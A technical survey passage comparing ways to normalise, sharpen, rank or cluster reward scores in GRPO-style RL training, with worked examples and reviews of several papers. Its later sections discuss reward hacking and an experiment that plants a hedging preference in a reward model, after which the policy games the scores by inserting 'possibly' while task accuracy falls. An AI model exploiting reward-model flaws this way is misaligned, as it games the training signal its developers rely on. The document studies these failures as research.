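For continuous scores from a reward model, the evidence favours centring the rewards and multiplying them by a fixed number. Dividing by a running or batch standard deviation instead has nearly the same effect and also adapts when the unit of the scores changes. However, the deviation is worth monitoring, because if it shrinks, the division enlarges errors in the scores and weakens the KL penalty. None of these methods restores real differences between responses that the reward model compresses on some prompts.

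A compromise is to add a constant to the group deviation. Trainers already add a tiny one, such as 0.0001, to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.1, the top answer would get 0.89 in Group A and 0.31 in Group B. The top answer in compressed A would get only 0.22, so choosing the constant requires knowing how large the scorer's errors are.

Scoring the same answers several times gives a first estimate of the noise in the scores. If the scores of one answer vary as much as the scores of different answers, the group deviation mostly measures noise, and dividing by it is a mistake. This test misses errors that the scorer repeats every time. A reward model that always produced Group B's scores would pass, even though the eight answers are equally good. Only independent judgments of quality would expose that error.

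## Methods that widen the gaps between scores

Dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation multiplies all the gaps between them by the same number. Some recent methods change the relative sizes of the gaps or separate tied scores.

Several of these methods only *sharpen* the scores, which means that they compute new scores from the old ones, sometimes with random numbers, and use no further evidence about the answers. Sharpening can speed up learning, but it can't add information about the answers' quality. If the new scores keep the answers in the same order, every pair that the scorer ranked wrongly is still ranked wrongly, often with a wider gap. Other methods use new evidence, for example by comparing answers side by side or by learning which rubric criteria separate good answers from poor ones.

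### Pushing scores to the ends of their range

Because a low reward variance can slow learning, one remedy is to make the variance as large as possible. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, do this with an algorithm called GRPOVI. Its inputs are a group's scores, sorted so that $r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_n$, and the probability $p_i$ that the initial policy gives each answer, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. It replaces the scores with the values $z_i$ that solve

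$$\max_z \sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \le z_i \le M, \quad \sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i p_i r_i, \quad z_1 \ge \dots \ge z_n.$$

The new scores stay between fixed limits $m$ and $M$, keep the same weighted mean, and never reverse the order of two answers. Because the mean is fixed, maximising the sum of squares maximises the variance.

The solution gives the best answers $M$, the worst answers $m$, and any others a single value in between. If it had two different values strictly between $m$ and $M$, the trainer could increase the variance by raising the higher one and lowering the other while keeping the mean fixed.

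With equal weights and limits of 0 and 3, Group A's scores become 3, 3, 3, 2.2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which separates the four good answers from the fair and poor ones. Group B's answers are equally good, but five get 3, one gets 1 and two get 0. Group B's variance rises from 0.00075 to 1.75, almost as high as Group A's new variance of 2.02.

The clean split in Group A is partly luck, because the mean and the limits determine how many answers get the top score, regardless of where the natural gaps between scores fall. With limits of 0 and 5, Group A would get 5, 5, 1.2 and five zeros, so one good answer would score the same as the poor ones.

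The theorem about variance gives this method only limited support. It concerns the variance over all the answers a policy might give, but GRPOVI changes the scores of only the sampled answers, whose total probability is tiny if they are long. GRPOVI also passes its scores to standard GRPO, which divides by their standard deviation. This cancels the increase in their spread and leaves only the change in their relative spacing.

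Training was nevertheless faster in the team's experiments. They trained Pythia models on UltraFeedback prompts with two public reward models and used a third, ArmoRM, to measure true quality. After the same number of steps, policies trained with GRPOVI had clearly higher ArmoRM scores than those trained with GRPO, averaged over four runs. The experiments did not include another three-level reward, such as one that splits the scores at their widest gaps, so they don't show whether maximising the variance matters.

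### Breaking ties with noise

GRPOVI can separate answers with identical scores only by an arbitrary choice. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, separate them at random. They add a random number with mean zero to each pass/fail or other discrete reward before GRPO centres and divides the rewards:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

In most of their experiments, the noise $\varepsilon_i$ had a standard deviation of about 0.029. It has little effect in a group with four passes and four failures, where it shifts each advantage by about 0.06. But in a uniform group, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the noise up to a standard deviation of 1, just as it enlarges the small gaps in Group B.

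The resulting updates have no preferred direction. Because the noise doesn't depend on the answer, its expected contribution to the undivided policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = 0.$$

The noisy score depends on the answer only through the original score, so it cannot be used to tell which of two tied answers is better.

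The theorem on minimum training time concerns the exact gradient of the expected reward, which noise with mean zero leaves unchanged. It therefore does not support Wei and colleagues' further argument that noise speeds up training by raising the reward variance, which lowers the minimum time in the theorem.

With Gaussian noise, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still rose from 89.1 to 90.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 48.0 to 52.6 percent on the harder MATH benchmark. ReDit was already more accurate after 1,000 steps than GRPO was after 9,000. Much larger noise hurt performance, and adding noise to continuous scores from a reward model had no visible effect.

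Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise encourages exploration and keeps the policy moving where the gradient would otherwise vanish. They cite evidence that even purely random rewards can improve Qwen models, so they repeated the GSM8K test on Llama and Mistral models, which also improved. The full-sized random updates can't be the whole explanation, because ReDit also raised accuracy from 86.1 to 87.7 percent with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division and so keeps the noise small. But with RACE's rubric scores, putting nearly uniform groups back into training lowered the results. It remains unclear why noise helped in ReDit.

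### Stretching crowded rubric scores

Scores that are close but not tied may still reflect real differences. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula that scores a transcription by comparing it with the correct text. A transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9.

Their trainer stretches each criterion's scores within the group before adding the criteria together. A threshold separates failing scores from passing ones and determines the new range:

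- If some answers pass and others fail, the scores run from 0 to 1.
- If all answers pass, the scores run from 0.5 to 1.
- If all answers fail, the scores run from 0 to 0.5.

The lowest score moves to the bottom of the new range, the highest moves to the top, and the others keep their relative positions. Without the threshold, the best answer in a group of failures would get full credit.

For example, passing scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91 become 1, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5. But scores of 0.994, 0.993, 0.992 and 0.990 become the same four numbers. The method therefore works well only if small gaps between the original scores are reliable, which is more plausible for a formula that counts mistakes than for a judge's opinion.

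The stretch also affects a later rule, under which the trainer sets an answer's whole reward to zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more. An answer that originally scores 0.99 on two essential criteria gets full credit on both if no other answer in the group does better, but its whole reward becomes zero if another answer scores 1 on both.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on each of three datasets. With the full method, it averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with ordinary training on verifiable answers. Besides the stretch, the full method included detailed rubrics, formula checks and a specially trained grader. Yu and colleagues did not test the method without the stretch, so the effect of the stretch alone is unknown.

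### Replacing scores with ranks

Ranking gives up the size of the gaps altogether. GOPO, the method that Choi and colleagues base on the argument that a reward model's order is more reliable than its distances, gives the answer with rank $\rho_i$ the advantage

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}.$$

The best answer has rank 1 and gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. The table compares these advantages with those of GRPO. The last column shows the toy policy's probabilities after one GOPO update.

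| Group A score | Group B score | GRPO, Group A | GRPO, Group B | GOPO, both groups | Probability after GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 (good) | 2.04 | +1.02 | +1.46 | +2.00 | 44.0% |
| 2.05 (good) | 2.03 | +0.95 | +1.10 | +1.43 | 24.8% |
| 2.00 (good) | 2.02 | +0.87 | +0.73 | +0.86 | 14.0% |
| 1.95 (good) | 2.01 | +0.80 | +0.37 | +0.29 | 7.9% |
| 1.20 (fair) | 1.99 | −0.29 | −0.37 | −0.29 | 4.5% |
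| 1.15 (fair) | 1.98 | −0.36 | −0.73 | −0.86 | 2.5% |
| 0.40 (poor) | 1.97 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −1.43 | 1.4% |
| 0.35 (poor) | 1.96 | −1.53 | −1.46 | −2.00 | 0.8% |

Both groups get the same advantages, so GOPO separates the equally good answers in Group B as strongly as it separates the good and poor answers in Group A.

Ranking also distorts the update within Group A. The gap between the lowest good score and the highest fair one is 15 times the gap between neighbouring good scores, but ranking makes them equal. As a result, the probability of one good answer falls from 12.5 to 7.9 percent, but would rise to 18.8 percent under GRPO. If answers of the same level are equally good, any score differences within a level are errors. These errors account for 14 percent of Group A's total squared advantages under GOPO, compared with 0.4 percent under GRPO.

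Ranking helps when one score is far from the rest. Suppose the reward model scores the worst answer in Group A at −10 instead of 0.35. GRPO then gives the other poor answer a slightly positive advantage of +0.08 and the good answers only about +0.5, while GOPO's advantages don't change. In a group of $G$ answers, a single outlier's advantage can reach $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size under GRPO, or 2.6 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. GOPO limits it to 2.

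GOPO's formula has no rule for ties. If a program breaks them arbitrarily, a group of answers with identical scores still gets full-sized advantages, assigned in a random order. Giving tied answers their average rank would avoid this. The problem matters less for continuous scores from a reward model, which rarely tie, than for marks from a judge.

### Faster learning or larger steps?

Choi and colleagues used GOPO and GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following. After the same number of training steps, GPT-5, used as the judge, usually preferred answers from the models trained with GOPO. For the largest model, it preferred them in 52 to 61 percent of comparisons on summaries and 46 to 59 percent on chat, depending on the checkpoint and sampling temperature. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the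 steps.

However, GOPO also uses larger advantages. The average squared advantage in a group without ties is 1 under GRPO and

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

under GOPO. For the groups of eight in these experiments it is 1.71, which makes a typical advantage 31 percent larger. Choi and colleagues show that the random part of the squared gradient grows by the same factor of 1.71. They connect this to the faster growth of the KL divergence from the starting policy that they observed under GOPO.

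The comparison does not control for this difference. Both methods used the same learning rate, and no run matched them on step size or KL divergence. For the larger models, the team stopped training when GOPO's policy reached a set KL divergence, and GRPO's policy had probably moved less by then.

The missing control would be to divide all of GOPO's advantages by 1.31, which would keep their even spacing but remove their extra size. In the toy policy, the combined probability of Group A's good answers rises to 84 percent with GRPO, 91 percent with GOPO and 85 percent with the scaled-down GOPO advantages. Six of the seven percentage points that GOPO gains over GRPO therefore come from its larger step.

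The toy policy can't show how much of the difference in real training has the same cause. If progress were proportional to the size of the advantages, GOPO would need 76 percent as many steps as GRPO, which would explain about half of the reported saving. The larger advantages would explain less with Adam, which largely cancels constant factors in the gradient. They would still weaken any KL penalty in the loss by about a quarter, relative to the reward.

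Another comparison suggests that GOPO mostly reaches a similar policy sooner. In five set-ups, Choi and colleagues compared the final GRPO policy with a GOPO policy from earlier in training that had the same validation reward. GPT-5 rated the GOPO answers better in only 50 to 53 percent of comparisons. A higher learning rate might have sped up GRPO in the same way.

### Ranking old scores or comparing answers anew

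In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of ranking from the effect of larger advantages. For tasks without a checkable answer, they replace the scores with evenly spaced ranks from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. After GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the advantages in a group of eight run from +1.53 to −1.53. These advantages are evenly spaced, like GOPO's, but smaller.

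Niu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks and tested it on WritingBench, where a separate model grades the texts. They used two public reward models, first with their original scores and then with ranks computed from those scores. They also trained a *ranking reward model*, which reads several answers together and ranks them.

| Source of the reward | Original scores | Ranks |
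|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| URM reward model | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Ranking reward model | – | 81.3 |

Ranking the existing scores of the two reward models improved results by 0.8 and 1.6 points. The ranking reward model scored about 6.6 points above the better of those two models with ranks. It adds information because it evaluates the answers again, side by side, as GRRM does for translations. It also picked better texts than the Skywork model in best-of-N sampling with eight answers, so it must have ordered the answers better.

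The ranking model also had different training data, so the gain can't be credited to comparison alone. Its training labels came partly from a stronger language model, which ranked the answers when a reward model's scores contradicted what was known about which answers were correct. The ranking model reads only four answers at a time, so an answer's initial rank in a group of eight depends on which three others it is compared with.

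For tasks with checkable answers, Niu and colleagues keep the pass/fail score and add a bonus:

$$r_i = v_i + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho_i} - 1\right),$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the lowest rank. The bonus is zero for the last-ranked answer and almost 0.1 for the first, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. The trainer also prevents correct answers from getting an advantage below −0.001 and wrong ones from getting more than +0.001. If all eight answers are correct, the policy therefore learns to prefer the higher-ranked ones without being pushed far away from the others.

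The ranks depend first on correctness, then on length in steps of 2,048 tokens, and last on the ranking model. Shorter correct answers rank higher than longer ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 55.4 percent on eight mathematics benchmarks with this reward and 53.4 percent with GRPO, and its answers became 7 percent shorter. In another test with a different training set, removing the correctness rule lowered average accuracy from 47.1 to 45.7 percent, while removing the length rule left it almost unchanged at 47.2 percent.

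### Weighting the criteria of a rubric

Rubrics can also help distinguish tied answers, because two answers can earn the same total by satisfying different criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences in a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT). Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. RRT treats each criterion as a test question and each answer as a student.

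An answer of quality $z$ satisfies criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which half of the answers pass. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply the probability rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and keeps learning from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains an answer's whole pattern of passes and failures, given a normal distribution of qualities around zero.

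Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each has a discrimination of 1, and the qualities have a variance of 1. Three answers each fail a different criterion and pass the other two, so they tie if every criterion is worth one point. RRT gives 0.37 to the answer that fails the middle criterion, 0.34 to the one that fails the hardest, and 0.25 to the one that fails the easiest.

These differences depend on the shape of the curve. If a logistic curve replaces $\Phi$ and the discriminations are equal, the score depends only on the number of passes, so the three answers tie again. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than 0.01. Yet Yazdani and colleagues found that, with equal discriminations, the normal curve separated 83 percent of pairs with equal pass counts on a medical dataset and 39 percent on a scientific one, while the logistic curve separated none.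 The data can hardly show which curve is right, so the differences that break these ties are weak evidence about quality. Learned discriminations have a firmer basis, because they reflect how well each criterion agrees with the others.

Across 12 combinations of dataset and policy, RRT produced between 2 and 58 percent fewer tied pairs than a weighted sum of points. In a separate analysis, the tie rate fell by about 2.2 percentage points on the medical data and 1.5 on the scientific data, regardless of group size. Answers with the same verdict on every criterion still tie.

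To test whether the estimated qualities were informative, the team hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. They measured the chance that a passed criterion got a higher prediction than a failed one. When they mixed different criteria together, this chance was 79.5 percent for RRT and 69.3 percent for a plain average of the other verdicts. When they compared different answers on the same criterion, which is the comparison that advantages depend on, it was 65.8 percent for both. RRT was therefore better than the plain average at predicting which criteria were hard, but no better at predicting which answers would pass a given criterion.

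With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Qwen3.5-4B satisfied an average of 75.1 percent of criteria when trained with RRT and 73.4 percent when trained with the weighted sum. For two other policies, the differences between RRT and the weighted sum were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run. Versions that set the difficulties from observed pass rates and kept all discriminations equal did at most about 0.2 points better than the weighted sum. Using the normal curve to break ties therefore added almost nothing, and the gain on Qwen3.5-4B seems to come from what the network learned about the criteria.

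### Evidence on reward hacking

None of the main experiments in these six papers tracks the training reward and an independent measure of quality until the two diverge. Choi and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, used judges that did not supply the training reward, but neither group tested for reward hacking. ReDit's accuracy gains are better evidence of true quality because the test problems have known answers. The noise that ReDit adds to the reward is also hard to exploit, because the same answer gets a new random number each time.

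GRPOVI's evaluation with ArmoRM comes closest to a direct test, and there quality rose along with reward. However, training made only one pass over the prompts, and in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the harm from an imperfect reward model appeared only with longer training.

Yu and colleagues tested their grader on 1,000 answers designed to be faulty. The grader gave undeserved credit 18.0 percent of the time on answers written to fool it, compared with 21.2 percent when it judged every criterion itself without formula checks. For answers that never stated a final result, the figures were 11.5 and 15.1 percent. The tests didn't measure how often a policy learns to exploit these weaknesses or what effect the stretching has. With a threshold of 0.5, the stretching would turn an undeserved score of 0.6 into full credit if the rest of the group failed.

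Yazdani and colleagues corrupted some of the judge's verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those computed from the share of criteria satisfied under the original verdicts. RRT preserved the advantages better than the plain share when the errors affected only some criteria, but worse when the simulated judge was too lenient with long answers. A policy could exploit this leniency by writing longer answers, but the policies trained with RRT wrote shorter answers than those trained with the weighted sum.

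RRT poses a more specific risk because it gives surprising verdicts more weight. If an answer has an estimated 10 percent chance of satisfying a criterion, a pass shifts the quality estimate nine times as much as a failure. If a judge wrongly passes answers, the undeserved rewards would therefore be largest on hard criteria. The corruption tests used fixed answers, so they can't show whether a policy would learn to produce answers that trigger these errors.

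## Score gaps between equally good answers, and how grouping removes them

The eight answers in Group B are equally good, but ranking their scores, or dividing them by their standard deviation, turns the small gaps between the scores into large advantages. The opposite approach gives answers of similar quality the same score before computing advantages, which removes the gaps.

Viswanathan and colleagues distinguish helpful from harmful variance and argue for this approach. They call a reward model *oversensitive* when it gives different scores to equally good answers. These gaps train the policy to produce whatever the higher-scoring answers happen to share, such as a tone or a particular phrase, which is often easier to learn than the task.

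### Eight answers about Wimbledon

The example prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight answers name someone who won a title that year, so those six are equally good. The table gives the answers' ArmoRM scores and how far each lies from the mean of all eight.

| Answer | Title in 2019 | ArmoRM score | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | 0.084 | +0.037 |
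| Simona Halep | Women's singles | 0.074 | +0.027 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | 0.048 | +0.001 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | 0.042 | −0.005 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | 0.032 | −0.015 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | 0.031 | −0.016 |
| Jack Sock | None | 0.035 | −0.012 |
| Martina Hingis | None | 0.031 | −0.016 |

If a policy gave these eight answers, a mean-centred update would make three of the six correct ones less likely and would penalise Farah and Cabal more than Sock, a wrong answer. Both singles champions score well above all four doubles champions, perhaps because they are more famous, but the prompt doesn't require a famous winner.

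Skywork V1, another public reward model, scores Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, though both answers are right. That 18-point gap is nearly as large as the range of its scores, the lowest of which is −21.9, for Hingis.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. Let $u$ be an answer's true quality, which takes whole-number values, and let $\varepsilon$ be a tolerance below which a score gap counts as a tie. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that a better answer scores higher by more than the tolerance:

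$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big).$$

*Specificity* is the chance that two equally good answers tie:

$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

The Wimbledon answers form 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer and 16 pairs of equal quality. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM ranks the right answer higher in 7 of the 12 unequal pairs (58 percent) and ties 3 of the 16 equal pairs (19 percent). With no tolerance, it ties none of the equal pairs.

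Ordinary accuracy mixes the two measures. If a share $q$ of all pairs consists of equally good answers, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,S(0) + (1-q)\,D(0).$$

Of Group A's 28 pairs, 20 contain answers from different levels and 8 contain answers from the same level. The group's scores order all 20 unequal pairs correctly but tie none of the 8 equal pairs, so their accuracy is 71 percent. On a benchmark that used only the unequal pairs, their accuracy would be 100 percent.

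A low tie rate is good when one answer in each pair is better, but a scorer that never ties has a specificity of zero on equally good answers. Some evaluations still count every tie as a fault, including the one in *IdeaReward* (2026), which trains reward models to compare research ideas. Its models tie on about 1 percent of pairs or fewer, while judges that give whole-number ratings often tie on more than 40 percent.

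### What a well-placed threshold can do

Suppose answers fall into two quality classes, $u = 0$ and $u = 1$, and the reward model's scores follow

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y),$$

where $s$ is the distance between the classes, $d$ is an arbitrary offset and $\eta$ is an error spread uniformly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The two classes then fill neighbouring ranges of scores without overlapping, so a better answer always scores higher. Although $\eta$ looks like random noise across many answers, it is a fixed function of each answer, so the policy can learn to raise it.

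With the tolerance measured in units of $s$, the difference between two independent errors has a triangular distribution, which gives

$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2, \qquad S(\varepsilon) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. Their average, $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon - \tfrac34\varepsilon^2$, peaks at 5/6 when $\varepsilon = 2/3$, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. A threshold midway between the two classes does better. If every score above it becomes 1 and every score below it becomes 0, both measures equal 1.

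The comparison with 5/6 favors the raw scores, because policy-gradient training responds to every gap, however small. With no tolerance ($\varepsilon = 0$), the raw scores average only 1/2.

However, the threshold has to be near the midpoint. If it lies a distance $m$ away, again in units of $s$ and at most one half, it splits one of the classes. With equally common classes, the average falls to $1 - m + m^2/2$. It drops below 5/6 once $m$ exceeds 0.18, and is only 0.625 when the threshold passes through the centre of one class.

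Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors, which make the classes' scores overlap. They prove that a midpoint threshold still has a higher average than the raw scores at every tolerance below the distance between the classes. But it loses more discriminative ability than the uniform case suggests. When the errors' standard deviation is half the distance between the classes, raw scores order 92 percent of unequal pairs correctly and reverse 8 percent. The threshold reverses only 2.5 percent, but it ties 27 percent and orders only 71 percent correctly. It also ties 73 percent of the equal pairs, which the raw scores never tie.

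### Reward clustering

In practice the classes are unknown, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers with an algorithm called *reward clustering*, which doesn't require training the reward model further.

1. The reward model scores each answer as usual. It then scores the answer four more times with *dropout*, which switches off a random 2 percent of the network's units on each pass. The variation across these passes gives a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for each score $\hat\mu_i$.
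2. For each pair of answers, the algorithm treats the two scores as independent normal variables. Let $g = \hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j$ be the measured gap and $v$ its standard deviation, so that $v^2 = \hat\sigma_i^2 + \hat\sigma_j^2$. The probability that the two scores lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other is then

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\!\Big(\frac{\Delta + g}{v}\Big) + \Phi\!\Big(\frac{\Delta - g}{v}\Big) - 1.$$

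3. It merges answers into clusters by *complete linkage*, which joins two clusters only if every answer in one is close enough to every answer in the other. Here close enough means that $P_{ij}$ exceeds a limit $p^*$.
4. It orders the clusters by their mean score and gives the answers in each cluster the same whole-number reward.

Complete linkage prevents chains. Without it, a run of closely spaced scores could join the best answer to the worst.

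The extra passes are cheap. They lowered training speed from 64 to 56 prompts per minute and made GRPO runs about 15 percent longer.

If $\Delta$ is 0.3 and dropout barely changes the scores, Group A splits into its good, fair and poor answers, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. These are close to the advantages from the original scores, but answers of the same quality now get the same advantage. Group B becomes a single cluster, so all its advantages are zero.

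However, the compressed version of Group A also becomes a single cluster, because all eight of its scores lie within 0.07 of one another. Grouping therefore removes Group A's real differences along with Group B's errors. It protects against oversensitivity but may slow learning, a risk that Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge.

Grouping also does not keep a policy's answers varied. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when all correct answers share one advantage, the training objective does not depend on how the policy divides its probability among them. The policy can still come to favour some correct answers by chance, because the trainer reinforces only the answers it samples.

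### Where the edges fall

A group's boundaries matter as much as the number of groups. The table applies four rules to the two example groups.

| Rule | Group A: good; fair; poor | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest 0.5 | 2, 2, 2, 2; 1, 1; 0.5, 0.5 | All 2 |
| Round down to a whole number | 2, 2, 2, 1; 1, 1; 0, 0 | Four at 2, four at 1 |
| 1 above the group's median, 0 below | 1, 1, 1, 1; 0, 0; 0, 0 | Four at 1, four at 0 |
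| Cluster with $\Delta = 0.3$ | 2, 2, 2, 2; 1, 1; 0, 0 | All equal |

Rounding scores to the nearest 0.5 recovers Group A's three levels and gives every answer in Group B the same score, so Group B's GRPO advantages are all zero. Rounding down instead puts Group A's good answer that scored 1.95 with the fair ones, which changes its advantage from +0.80 to −0.16.

In Group B, rounding down creates two false classes, with advantages of +1 and −1. In the toy policy, the combined probability of the four answers in the upper class then rises from 50 percent to 88 percent. Without rounding, GRPO would raise it to 86 percent, so this grouping gives no protection. A split at the median has the same fault because it always divides a group in two.

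Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores that differs between prompts, and with fixed edges this offset can also change how answers are grouped. Adding 0.25 to all of Group B's scores changes no comparison between its answers, but rounding to the nearest 0.5 then turns four of the scores into 2.5 and four into 2. Clustering avoids this because it uses only the differences between scores.

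Grouping still depends on the unit of the reward scores, so each reward model needs its own $\Delta$. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the settings using only 13 handwritten prompts whose answers they had sorted into classes of equal quality. They set $\Delta$ to 10 for Skywork V1 and V2, 5 for GRM, and 0.08 for ArmoRM. The limit $p^*$ was 0.6 for GRM and 0.8 for the others.

These settings would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones in the Wimbledon example. ArmoRM's eight scores there span only 0.053, so a $\Delta$ of 0.08, taken at face value, would put them all in one cluster unless dropout moved the scores a lot. With Skywork V1, if dropout moves each score by about 2 points, Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would form one cluster, but Cabal and Farah, who are also right, would share the lower cluster with Sock and Hingis.

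Clustering leaves fewer false distinctions between equally good answers, but those that remain can have large effects. If a cluster boundary separates one answer from seven others that are just as good, GRPO gives that answer the largest positive or negative advantage possible in a group of eight, however small the original score gap was.

A cruder safeguard is to drop groups whose scores hardly differ. *StructReward* (2026) excludes any group whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.0001, to avoid "artificial preferences" among answers that score effectively the same. Group B's standard deviation of 0.027 is far above that cut-off, so the group would be kept. A cut-off high enough to exclude it would also exclude compressed A.

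The boundaries between score groups can also be chosen according to how reliably the judge tells levels apart. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that writes research reports and learns from rubric scores. At first the judge marked each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied. Other judges and human experts both agreed with a judge least often on "partially satisfied". StepFun therefore merged that level with "not satisfied" for desirable features, and with "fully satisfied" for faults. Both choices give the model the lower of the two possible scores, but StepFun doesn't compare this version with the three-level one.

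### Results on a benchmark of ties

Viswanathan and colleagues tested clustering on the ties section of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one or more right answers and at least three wrong ones. They treated all right answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They normalised the scores within each prompt and used a tolerance of 0.10, which suited the raw scores best in most settings. Each cell shows the result in percent for raw scores, then for clustered ones.

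| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Even with the tolerance, the raw scores separated more than half of the equally good pairs. Clustering raised specificity for every model. GRM had the largest gain, but also the largest loss of discriminative ability.

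The benchmark's score fell for all four. It gives 60 percent of the weight to the share of prompts on which every right answer outscores every wrong one, so one tie between a right and a wrong answer is enough to fail a prompt. For GRM, that share dropped from 83 to 35 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues rightly object that the score tolerates oversensitivity up to a point, but the drop also reflects a real loss, because a policy cannot learn to avoid a wrong answer that shares a cluster with a right one.

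Splitting each group at its median gave a lower average than the raw scores for every reward model, as the Group B example would suggest. Averaging the four dropout scores didn't help either, so the benefit comes from the clusters.

The dropout estimate itself may contribute little. For Skywork V1, using 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes gave averages between 70.7 and 70.9, about the same as the 70.8 from raw scores. The main comparison reported 74.9, although both experiments included a run with the default four passes. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain the difference. They note that developers usually train reward models without dropout, which makes it an inexact measure of a model's uncertainty. Dropout also can't reveal a bias that every pass repeats, so the method depends heavily on $\Delta$.

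### A planted preference for hedging

A benchmark shows how a scorer rates fixed answers. To test what a policy learns from oversensitive scores, the same team planted a harmless-looking preference in a reward model's training data.

The main task was to follow precise instructions that a program can check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote answers in confident or hedged language, some of which followed the instructions and some of which didn't. In most training pairs, one answer was correct and the other incorrect, and both had the same style. In the remaining 10 or 20 percent, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used more words such as "possibly" and "maybe" and avoided words such as "very".

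With 20 percent of such pairs, the policy trained on raw scores first improved at the task and then got worse, while its hedging kept increasing. It answered one riddle by guessing a casino, and by step 112 it was inserting "possibly" into phrase after phrase. With clustered scores, the policy hedged somewhat more than before but maintained its task performance, and its answer to the riddle stopped changing after step 64. With 10 percent, the raw scores still lowered performance, but the hedging was not obviously excessive. The results are averages over three runs. Clipping extreme scores worked well at 10 percent but failed badly at 20 percent.

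GRPO's normalisation probably explains why the damage came late. Early in training, most groups contain both right and wrong answers, and the large reward gap between them mostly determines the advantages. Once every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only by the small bonus for hedging, and the normalisation enlarges that difference, as it does the gaps in Group B. Clustering gives all those answers the same reward if the bonus is smaller than $\Delta$.

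### Training with ordinary reward models

The planted trait was simple, and the team knew about it. In their most realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four public reward models on 60,000 prompts. Half were instruction-following and mathematics tasks, and half were ordinary chat requests. They used GRPO with eight answers per prompt, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting, and tested the policies on three benchmarks.

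Clustering did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the team counts the other 14 as ties. The table gives percent accuracy on the MATH benchmark, first after training with raw scores and then with clustered scores. The model reached 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | KL coefficient 0.01 | KL coefficient 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
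| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
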